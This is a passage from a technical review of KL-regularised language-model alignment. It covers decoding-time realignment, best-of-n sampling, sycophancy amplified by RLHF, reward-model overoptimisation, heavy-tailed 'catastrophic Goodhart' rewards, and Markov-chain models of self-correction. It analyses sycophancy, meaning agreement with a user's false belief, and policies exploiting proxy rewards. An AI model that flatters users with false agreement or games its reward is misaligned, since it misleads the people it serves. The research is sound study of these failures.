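Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used this identity to approximate the effect of retraining with a different penalty. At each token they added $\lambda$ times the tuned model's logits (the raw scores that determine its next-token probabilities) to $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference model's. The result is only approximate because their method normalises one token at a time, whereas the exact formula normalises over whole responses. They then trained models at the other penalties and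 compared them with the mixtures.

Liu and colleagues began with an artificial task in which a small summarisation model received a reward of 0 for summaries with a length between 40 and 50, and −1 for all others. Across the range of penalties, the mixtures and the retrained models earned about the same reward and produced summaries with similar distributions of length. The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. Starting from a model trained at $\beta=0.1$, they used mixtures to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01 and had Google's PaLM 2 judge the summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of the mixtures and the retrained models rose and fell together, even for penalties well below the original one. Both sets of results also showed that $\beta=0.1$ had been too strong.

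This is good evidence for the formula, but it supports a narrower claim than it may appear to. Every policy is the exact optimum for some reward, namely $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A mixture over whole responses is therefore always a tilted distribution for the tuned model's implicit reward, even if that reward is wrong. The comparison with retraining tests whether models trained at different penalties have the same implicit reward. Lengths and win rates suggest that they roughly do, but win rates are a coarse measure, since two models can tie while writing quite different responses.

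The agreement also has limits. At $\lambda=10$, a chat model began to run its words together. At $\lambda=5$, when the task was to rewrite arguments without adding anything, the model copied its source word for word and inserted stray characters. The formula can account for the copying, since a reward for adding nothing would favour it. The run-together words and stray characters look more like error, because a large $\lambda$ multiplies any inaccuracy in the tuned model's log-probabilities along with the signal.

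Running two models at once roughly doubles the time and memory needed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to match the mixture's next-token probabilities.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without any training, by drawing $n$ responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward. If this best-of-$n$ sampling gives nearly the same distribution as the formula, selection alone can reproduce the result of ideal training.

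Best-of-$n$ and the tilted distribution weight responses differently. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher than $y$. When no two responses tie, best-of-$n$ multiplies the reference probability of $y$ by $n\,U(y)^{n-1}$, while the tilted distribution multiplies it by $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The best-of-$n$ multiplier therefore depends only on rank, so a response that scores slightly higher than the rest gets the same boost as one that scores far higher. The two multipliers agree for every response only if the logarithm of $U$ is a linear function of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for single-token responses this happens only when the reward has an upper limit and values become exponentially more common as they approach it.

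The match is better for long responses. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, assume that a model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum of token rewards. They let $n$ grow exponentially with response length, at a rate that gives both methods the same KL budget. The divergence per token between the two distributions then goes to zero as responses get longer. Their proof uses a result close to the shortfall identity. By this result, a method that stays within the KL budget and comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible reward must be within $\epsilon/\beta$ nats of the tilted distribution.

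Real language models do not draw tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, provided the reward is still a sum of local terms. A judgement of whether a response is helpful can hardly be written as such a sum. The theorems also concern divergence per token, so the total can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than the length. Still, the match seems to hold beyond the cases the proofs cover. In simulations with random probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes, Yang and colleagues found a total divergence below 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

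The comparison so far is between two ideals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-$n$ with policies actually trained with PPO in the InstructGPT setup. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement.

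This counts against treating a trained model as the tilted distribution. The tilted distribution earns the most reward that any policy can at its divergence, so a policy that falls well short of best-of-$n$ cannot be close to it. Gao and colleagues note that training can change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without adding reward. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, however, so nothing discouraged these changes. When they added a penalty, the policies earned more of the reward they were trained on at a given divergence, as the formula suggests.

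### Traits that come along with the reward

The tilted distribution makes any trait more common if it goes with high reward, whether or not the trait makes a response better, and the size of the change has an exact formula. Let $g(y)$ be any measurable trait of a response, for example 1 if it contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the optimum is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Since $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, subtracting the reference average leaves a covariance:

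$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$ and $Z$ is close to 1, so to first order in $1/\beta$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,r).$$

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is $q(1-q)\Delta$, where $q$ is the share of reference responses that have the trait and $\Delta$ is how much higher they score on average than the others.

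*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives these results and applies them to sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user's mistake 30% of the time, and agreeing responses score 0.2 higher than corrections. At $\beta=1$ the approximation predicts a rise of $0.3\times0.7\times0.2\approx0.04$, to 34%. At $\beta=0.1$ it predicts 72%, and the exact answer is 76% if all the responses within each group score the same. A model that almost never agrees with the mistake has $q$ near zero, so it barely changes.

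When the penalty is weak, the approximation can get the direction of change wrong, because the exponential gives rare high scores a lot of weight. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in a hundred scores 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement has a much higher average score, so training with a strong penalty makes it more common. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.45, the few high-scoring corrections gain enough weight to make agreement less common than in the reference model.

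A reward for agreement could come from the preferences of the judges who compare responses. Earlier research cited by Shapira and colleagues found that judges tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of a judge preferring the agreeing response is positive. Judges can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons while it still gets the lower average reward. For example, if they prefer nine in ten agreeing responses 60% of the time and the remaining one only 1% of the time, they prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is negative.

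Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to tone, since the two instructions also produce different styles of writing.

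They then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a separate model. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the covariance argument predicts. The test is fair because the responses used to sort the questions came from a different model. The evidence from actual training is more limited. One PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than its fine-tuned starting point over the whole set of questions. Since the reward favoured agreement on only a minority of them, the theory predicts an overall rise only if the covariances on those questions were large enough to outweigh the rest.

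The formula also gives a remedy, which is to subtract a constant from the reward of every agreeing response. The right constant returns the rate of agreement to its reference level, and Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting policy is the closest to the original optimum. They did not train a model this way. Doing so would require a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and training would tend to exploit that program's mistakes too.

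### Overoptimisation

Quality is a trait, so the covariance argument applies to it. If the reward is correlated with quality, a little optimisation should improve quality. The effect of more optimisation depends on responses that the reference model rarely gives, on which a reward model has had little data to learn from.

Human judgements are too expensive to track this closely, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the large model's score, which they called the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

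With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, simple curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, for example. Gao and colleagues chose that curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

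The tilted distribution accounts for the beginning of these curves. For small movements the gain in gold score is about $\rho\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold under the reference model and the gold score has variance 1. That is a straight line in $d$. (The fitted curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, which Gao and colleagues regard as a flaw in the fit.)

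It also says where the peak must be. As the penalty weakens, the gold score of the optimal policy changes at a rate equal to the covariance of gold and proxy under that policy:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\text{gold}]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(\text{gold},\text{proxy}).$$

The gold score stops rising when, among the responses the policy now gives, a higher proxy score no longer goes with a higher gold score. This condition does not by itself predict when the peak will come, because that depends on how the two scores are related among responses that were initially rare. Some kinds of error never produce a peak. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise were normally distributed, the gold score would always rise with the proxy, only more slowly, so the fall they observed requires a different kind of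 error.

In reinforcement learning, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

Overoptimisation also occurs without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* and related methods invert the tilted formula to write the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then fit the policy directly to human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Correcting for the methods' tendency to favour long answers did not remove the overoptimisation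 and may have made it worse.

### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some imperfect rewards, no KL penalty is strong enough to make them safe. They write the reward as true usefulness plus an error, and ask how likely the reference model is to produce a response with an enormous error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$. They show that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

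Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that a reward above one million turns up once in $10^{12}$ responses. Raising that frequency to once in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward. The policy is unchanged in nearly every response, so the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats and the policy is as useful as before. If the probability of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same increase in average reward would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

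A heavy-tailed reward makes the tilted distribution's normalising constant $Z$ infinite at every $\beta$. The derivation required $Z$ to be finite, so there is no optimal policy, and policies no more useful than the reference model can make the objective arbitrarily large. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if usefulness and error are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, the optimal policy becomes arbitrarily useful as $\beta$ shrinks. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. Gao and colleagues' falling gold scores suggest the same.

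Real rewards seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its reward cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but it can behave that way over the range that matters.

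The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would usually find them, but they do conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards. The penalty permits good results when the reward is light-tailed but gives no protection when it is heavy-tailed. Capping the reward rules out this failure.

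## Can the theory explain why a model improves its answer on a second try?

When a user asks a model to check its work, the first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second. The tilted formula holds for any prompt, including this one, and its reference probabilities become the chances of moving from one answer to another. Tan and Hong use this to work out where a model ends up if it revises its answer repeatedly. They conclude that ideal training gives revision a consistent direction, so that the model drifts towards better answers and settles there. One of their formulas contains an easily corrected error, but the larger problem is that their assumptions already contain much of the conclusion.

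### Revision as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and not on how the process got there. Here the states are answers to a question. The transition kernel $T(g|f)$ is the probability that the model, shown answer $f$, replies with answer $g$, which may be the same answer. If $P_t(f)$ is the probability of answer $f$ after $t$ revisions, then

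$$P_{t+1}(g)=\sum_f P_t(f)\,T(g|f).$$

A distribution is stationary if this step leaves it unchanged. Many chains approach a single stationary distribution, whatever state they start in.

The simplest version has two states, right and wrong. Suppose a model fixes 15% of its wrong answers when it revises and spoils 5% of its right ones. If its accuracy starts at 60%, one revision fixes 6 answers in every hundred and spoils 3, so accuracy rises to 63%. If it starts at 90%, one revision fixes 1.5 and spoils 4.5, so accuracy falls to 87%. At 75%, the model fixes as many answers as it spoils, and repeated revision moves accuracy towards that level from either side.

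| First answer | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 70.1% | 73.4% | 75% |
| 90% | 87.0% | 84.6% | 79.9% | 76.6% | 75% |

If each revision corrects a share $c$ of a model's wrong answers and makes a share $d$ of its right ones wrong, accuracy tends to $c/(c+d)$ over repeated revisions. Each revision multiplies the gap between accuracy and this limit by $1-c-d$, which is 0.8 in the example. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive these formulas and test them on real models in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*.

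A model that is already accurate gains from a second try only if it fixes wrong answers at a much higher rate than it spoils right ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the condition for a gain as $c>d\,a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the current accuracy, $c$ is the fraction of wrong answers the model fixes and $d$ is the fraction of right answers it spoils. The multiplier on $d$ is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils 6% of its right answers therefore loses accuracy even if it fixes every mistake. Reitich applies this accounting to a well-known result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 school mathematics problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. The totals don't show how many of its nine wrong answers GPT-4 fixed, so it could have spoiled anywhere from 8 right answers, if it fixed none,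 to 17, if it fixed all nine.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counted both kinds of change for 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (causal inference). The last column of the table below applies the two-state formula to four of those cases.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Second answer | Implied limit |
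|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 77.8% | 92.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The two Llama models fix the same share of their mistakes. The larger one changes far fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it still loses accuracy, unlike the smaller one, because it starts above its limit. Across the whole study, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang warns that the way a program extracts answers can change these counts, so some of the recorded fixes may reflect tidier formatting rather than better reasoning.

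The rates also depend on the wording of the request, so a transition kernel describes a model together with a prompt. When Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ, all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed the model to change its answer produced more new errors than new corrections. Yang and colleagues also found that asking "Are you sure?" made Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fall towards a lower limit.

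### Do the rates stay constant?

The two-state formula can predict accuracy over many rounds of revision from the rates in a single round, but only if those rates stay the same. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from one round and compared the predicted curves with five rounds of actual revision, using selected combinations of eight models and eight benchmarks, and found a close match. They also artificially set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%. Its accuracy moved to the same final level each time, as the formula predicts.

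Their procedure showed the model only its latest answer, never the earlier ones, which helps to make the process a Markov chain. In an ordinary conversation the model sees everything it has written so far. Even with this restriction, treating all wrong answers as one state is an approximation, because some are easier to fix than others. Suppose the model fixes half of its wrong answers 30% of the time and never fixes the other half. The overall rate is 15% in the first round, 12% in the second and 10% in the third, since the stubborn errors make up more and more of what remains. (This ignores newly spoiled answers.)

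*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model gained little after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips, which a second look can catch, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. If that is right, the correction rate can fall as models get stronger, so we can't assume that a rate measured on a weak model holds for a strong one.

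*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) ran up to five passes and found almost no new information after the first revision. The two-state formula allows for this. A model that ignored its first answer and started again would be equally likely to be right whether that answer was right or wrong, so $c$ would equal $1-d$. The gap would then be multiplied by zero, and the chain would settle after one step.

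Reitich separately tested whether knowing only if an answer is right or wrong is enough to predict the next step. One model answered synthetic mathematics problems, then answered again after seeing a second model's solution, and a third model checked the result. Reitich multiplied the transition probabilities of the two steps and compared the result with the probabilities measured directly over both steps. Within each sample of 600 problems, the discrepancy averaged between 0.02 and 0.06 across groups of problems, though it reached 0.13 in one group. The binary description worked reasonably well on average, but the test used a chain of different models rather than one model revising its own answer.

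### Detailed balance

A stationary distribution requires only that the total flow into each answer equals the total flow out. Detailed balance is stricter, because it requires the flows between every pair of answers to cancel:

$$\nu(f)\,T(g|f)=\nu(g)\,T(f|g),$$

where $\nu$ is the stationary distribution. Suppose a model shown answer A replies with B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. Shown B, it prefers C to A at the same odds, and shown C, it prefers A to B. In the long run each answer comes up a third of the time, so the distribution is stationary. But the model moves from A to B nine times as often as from B to A, and detailed balance fails.

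With only two states, detailed balance always holds, because a model that moves from wrong to right must move back before it can do so again. We therefore can't test it by counting right and wrong answers. A test needs at least three distinct answers, so that a loop is possible.

When detailed balance holds, there is a potential $V$, a single number for each answer, with

$$\log\frac{T(g|f)}{T(f|g)}=V(f)-V(g).$$

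The stationary probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{-V}$, so answers with a lower potential $V$ come up more often in the long run. The loop in the example has no consistent potential, because $V$ would have to fall at every step from A to B to C and back to A, yet return to its starting value.

### Tan and Hong's two assumptions

Tan and Hong assume that the reward for replacing an answer $f$ with $g$ is the difference in their quality, $r(f,g)=h(g)-h(f)$. The old answer's quality, $h(f)$, is the same for every possible revision of it, so it cancels in the tilted formula. Rewarding improvement therefore has the same optimum as rewarding the quality of the final answer. This form of reward requires a given answer to have the same quality whatever it replaced.

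They also assume that

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{pre}}(g|f)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(f|g)}=\frac{p(g)}{p(f)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model, which serves as the reference model, and $p$ is how common each answer is in the training data. Multiplying out gives $p(f)\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(g|f)=p(g)\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(f|g)$. This is detailed balance for the pretrained model, with the data distribution as its stationary distribution.

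They justify this assumption by supposing that the pretrained model reproduces the data well and that, at a coarse enough level of meaning, $f$ followed by $g$ is as common in the data as $g$ followed by $f$. That symmetry is questionable for revisions, because it would mean that people replace right answers with wrong ones as often as the reverse, whereas a written correction usually follows a mistake. It also implies that a pretrained model revising answers drawn from the data would not improve them on average, since revision would leave the distribution of answers unchanged. If the assumption is true, any improvement from that starting point has to come from the reward. If it is false because the data contain many corrections, the pretrained model may already have some ability to correct itself, which the theory leaves out.

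Applying the tilted formula to revision takes two more assumptions. The first is that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are one optimisation with one reward. Tan and Hong treat them this way, although supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum, as the previous section explained. One can still write the result as a tilt of the pretrained model for some reward, but this reward need not be a difference in quality. The second assumption is that training rewarded the model on prompts that contained an earlier answer, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. A model trained only on single answers might also get better at revising, but only because the network generalised, which the formula does not cover.

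### The potential, corrected

Under both assumptions, the ideal trained model revises with probabilities

$$T(g|f)=\frac{1}{Z(f)}\,\pi_{\text{pre}}(g|f)\,e^{(h(g)-h(f))/\beta}.$$

To find the potential, divide this by the same expression with $f$ and $g$ exchanged. Going backwards reverses the sign of the reward, so the difference in quality counts twice:

$$\log\frac{T(g|f)}{T(f|g)}=\frac{2\,(h(g)-h(f))}{\beta}+\log\frac{p(g)}{p(f)}+\log\frac{Z(g)}{Z(f)}.$$

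Tan and Hong keep only one of the two, and their potential therefore contains $h/\beta$ where it should contain $2h/\beta$. The corrected potential is

$$V(s)=-\frac{2h(s)}{\beta}-\log p(s)-\log Z(s).$$

The normalising constant $Z(s)$ contains a factor $e^{-h(s)/\beta}$ of its own, which cancels one of the two quality terms. Writing the rest out gives the stationary distribution:

$$\nu(s)\;\propto\;p(s)\;e^{h(s)/\beta}\;\sum_g \pi_{\text{pre}}(g|s)\,e^{h(g)/\beta}.$$

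An answer is common in the long run if it is common in the data, if it is good, and if the pretrained model tends to follow it with good answers. In the uncorrected version, the factor for the answer's own quality cancels, so its quality matters only through the sum.

We can check both formulas on a model that ignores its first answer. Each revision is then a fresh draw from the tilted distribution, $p(g)e^{h(g)/\beta}$ divided by a constant, so the long-run distribution must also be the tilted one. The corrected formula gives this result because the sum is the same for every answer. The uncorrected formula gives the data distribution, which would mean that training had changed nothing.

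The correction does not affect the theorem that a potential exists, but it changes how strongly the potential reflects quality. Even the corrected version does not rank answers by quality. If the sum is equal for a right and a wrong answer, a quality advantage of 1 at $\beta=0.25$ multiplies the right answer's long-run odds by about 55, so a wrong answer 100 times as common in the data would still come up nearly twice as often.

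### What ideal training does to the two rates

To see what the theory predicts for a second try, suppose that the pretrained model in the two-state example fixes 15% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, that a right answer has quality 1 and a wrong one 0, and that $\beta=1$. Ideal training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e\approx2.72$ at every revision, whether the previous answer was right or wrong. The trained model therefore fixes 32.4% of its wrong answers and spoils 1.9% of its right ones. Long-run accuracy rises from 75% to 94.5%, which agrees with the corrected formula, whereas the uncorrected potential would give 86.3%.

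The long-run odds of a correct answer have risen from 3:1 to about 17:1, a factor of 5.7. Tilting the long-run distribution once would have multiplied them by only 2.7. The gain is larger because the model often keeps its previous answer, so a good answer survives several rounds of favourable revision. For a model that nearly always keeps its answer, the factor approaches $e^2\approx7.4$, which reflects the doubled quality term.

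Training on the same reward also improves the first answer. The next table compares two cases on one question, with the first answer tilted by the same factor as the revisions.

| | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 60%, before training | 60.0% | 63.0% | +3.0 |
| Starting at 60%, after training | 80.3% | 85.2% | +4.9 |
| Starting at 90%, before training | 90.0% | 87.0% | −3.0 |
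| Starting at 90%, after training | 96.1% | 95.5% | −0.6 |

Training improves the second answer in both cases. But self-correction requires the second answer to be better than the first, and the formula doesn't guarantee that. The trained model in the last row has better revision rates than before, but revising still makes its answers worse on average. Whether a second try helps depends on the pretrained model's revision rates and on how much training has already improved the first answer.

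### What comes from the assumptions

With this kind of reward, the ideal trained model satisfies detailed balance if and only if the pretrained model does. The tilt multiplies the ratio $T(g|f)/T(f|g)$ by a number that depends on $g$ and divides it by the corresponding number for $f$, and a potential can absorb both. Tan and Hong point out that their theorem still holds with $h=0$, when there is no reward.

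They also prove several results about the path towards the stationary distribution. One is that the KL divergence from the current distribution of answers to the stationary one never increases. Their proof uses detailed balance, but the result holds for any chain with a stationary distribution, because applying the same random step to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. A falling divergence doesn't mean that the answers are improving. In the first two-state example, the divergence falls from 0.072 to 0.044 nats as the model's accuracy drops from 90% to 87%. The divergence also need not approach zero, since a chain that alternates between two answers for ever can keep the same divergence throughout.

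Another result is that the potential stops changing on average once the chain is stationary, but this too is true of any chain and any quantity. At 75% accuracy, the model in the example still fixes 3.75 of every hundred answers per round and spoils the same number, so there is no net gain.

The hitting-time bound comes closest to a claim that revision works. It limits how long the model takes, on average, to reach a chosen set of low-potential answers. Tan and Hong assume that from every answer outside the set, one revision lowers the potential by at least $\gamma$ on average. If the lowest possible potential is $m$, then the expected number of revisions from answer $f$ is at most

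$$\frac{V(f)-m}{\gamma}.$$

By the same reasoning, a walker who starts six metres above the lowest point and descends at least half a metre per step on average must reach it within twelve steps on average. The reasoning is correct, but it assumes the descent, which is the improvement that the theory was supposed to explain. The first two assumptions do not imply this descent. The condition fails if an answer outside the target set has a lower potential than everything the model usually replaces it with.

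The condition does hold in the two-state example. The potential is $\log 3\approx1.10$ higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and each revision of a wrong answer lowers it by 0.165 on average, so the bound is 6.7 revisions. This equals the true average waiting time, since a model that succeeds 15% of the time needs $1/0.15\approx6.7$ tries on average. However, reaching a right answer is useful only if something then stops the revision. Yang and colleagues simulated a perfect verifier that stopped revision at the first right answer, and accuracy climbed towards 100%. With the example's rates and a starting accuracy of 60%, five rounds would give 82% accuracy with such a verifier and 70% without one.

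The last result concerns speed. Let $L(t)$ be the average potential after $t$ revisions and $L_\infty$ its long-run value. Tan and Hong show that

$$|L(t)-L_\infty|\le\rho^{\,t}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\nu(V)}\;\chi(P_0\|\nu).$$

Here $\chi$ measures how far the starting distribution is from the stationary one, and $\rho$ is the largest absolute value among the kernel's eigenvalues, excluding the eigenvalue 1 that belongs to the stationary distribution. In the two-state example $\rho=0.8$, so the distance to the stationary distribution is multiplied by 0.8 each round. The absolute spectral gap is $1-\rho$. Detailed balance makes the eigenvalues real, which allows such a simple bound. The bound still concerns the potential, and it applies equally to a chain settling on worse answers.

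### Measuring the potential

Song, Cao and colleagues measured transitions between answers directly in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025, revised 2026). In their main word task, they gave GPT-5 nano a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26), such as EXCELLENT, and asked for another such word. They recorded 19,968 transitions among 645 words. In a second task, several language models proposed formulas to fit a data set, each time starting from an earlier formula. Pooled across models, this produced 50,228 transitions among 7,484 formulas.

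They fitted a potential by minimising the total penalty on transitions to answers with higher potential. Then, for pairs of answers with repeated transitions in both directions, they compared the difference in potential with the log ratio of the two transition probabilities. Detailed balance predicts that these quantities are equal apart from sampling noise.

Any potential fitted to the data will correlate with them somewhat, so Song and colleagues calculated two reference values. For the floor, they sent every transition to a random destination and refitted the potential. For the ceiling, they simulated a chain that satisfies detailed balance exactly, using the same number of samples. They also built a control task with meaningless states. The model saw a string of random integers and predicted the next one, and a program used its prediction as the seed for another random string.

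| Task | Model | Correlation | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words adding up to 100 | GPT-5 nano | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Fitting formulas | Several | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Five-letter words beginning with S | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random strings | GPT-5 nano | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random strings | Qwen2.5, five sizes | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The formula task comes close to its ceiling, and the main word task covers about four fifths of the distance from floor to ceiling. In a check on 620 loops of three formulas, the probabilities of going round in each direction were roughly equal within the error, as detailed balance requires. The result for five-letter words is less convincing, at a little over half the distance, and two further Qwen tasks had higher correlations but only 15 and 7 usable pairs. Detailed balance seems to be a fair approximation for some tasks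 and a rough one for others. The random strings show that it doesn't hold automatically. Song and colleagues also note on theoretical grounds that describing a model by an energy does not guarantee a potential over its answers.

In the formula task, 69.56% of the frequent transitions (those with a probability above 0.05) lowered the potential. This is weaker evidence of direction than it sounds, because under detailed balance a move that lowers the potential is more probable than its reverse, so a selection of probable moves will contain more downhill than uphill ones. The fitting procedure also adjusts the potential so that uphill moves are rare.

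Moving to a lower potential does not always improve an answer. Song and colleagues plotted the potential of each formula against its error on the data, and formulas with low potential did not necessarily fit well. They could approximate the potential using only a formula's structure and complexity, without the data it was supposed to fit. Once the formulas were fairly good, the direction in which the models tended to move no longer matched the direction of improvement. Song and colleagues recommend weakening this tendency at that point to allow more exploration.

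The word task makes the separation even clearer, because every valid word is an equally correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE all 3,500 times, but from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL only 31 times in 3,542. That puts PERSONAL 4.7 higher in potential, which means ATTITUDE is more than 100 times as frequent in the long run. If the two words have equal quality, Tan and Hong's second assumption requires ATTITUDE to be over 100 times as common as PERSONAL in the relevant data. That can't be true of ordinary English, so "the data" would have to mean something like past answers to this kind of puzzle.

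The same task shows that a model can reach a word quickly without settling on it. From 100 varied starting words, 89 Claude chains and 99 Gemini 2.5 Flash chains reached ATTITUDE within ten steps, while GPT-5 nano explored widely. Tan and Hong suggest that Claude and Gemini have a larger $\lambda_2$, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue. They measured no eigenvalues, and the inequality they offer for estimating $\lambda_2$ only limits it from above, so it can't show that a value is large. Gemini's behaviour also fits the explanation badly. Its valid replies were ATTITUDE (54.1%) or DISCIPLINE (45.9%), and since a repeated word did not count as valid, it must have alternated between them. Alternation produces an eigenvalue close to −1, which leaves $\lambda_2$ large but pushes $\rho$ close to 1, so the bound guarantees hardly any convergence.

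The main limitation of this evidence for the theory of KL-regularised training is that Song and colleagues compared different finished models and did not vary training. They describe the role of training in shaping the potential as an open question. Their results would fit equally well if pretraining had created the potential and reinforcement learning had never changed it. A direct test would be to measure the same model's transitions before and after reinforcement learning on revisions. The theory predicts that detailed balance would hold about equally well both times, and that the potential would fall most for answers that are good or tend to lead to good ones.

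## Where does the ability to self-correct come from?

Several experiments compare a model's revisions before and after training. In these experiments, the ability to self-correct could come from pretraining, worked examples of corrections, the reward, or practice on the model's own mistakes.

### Revising without feedback

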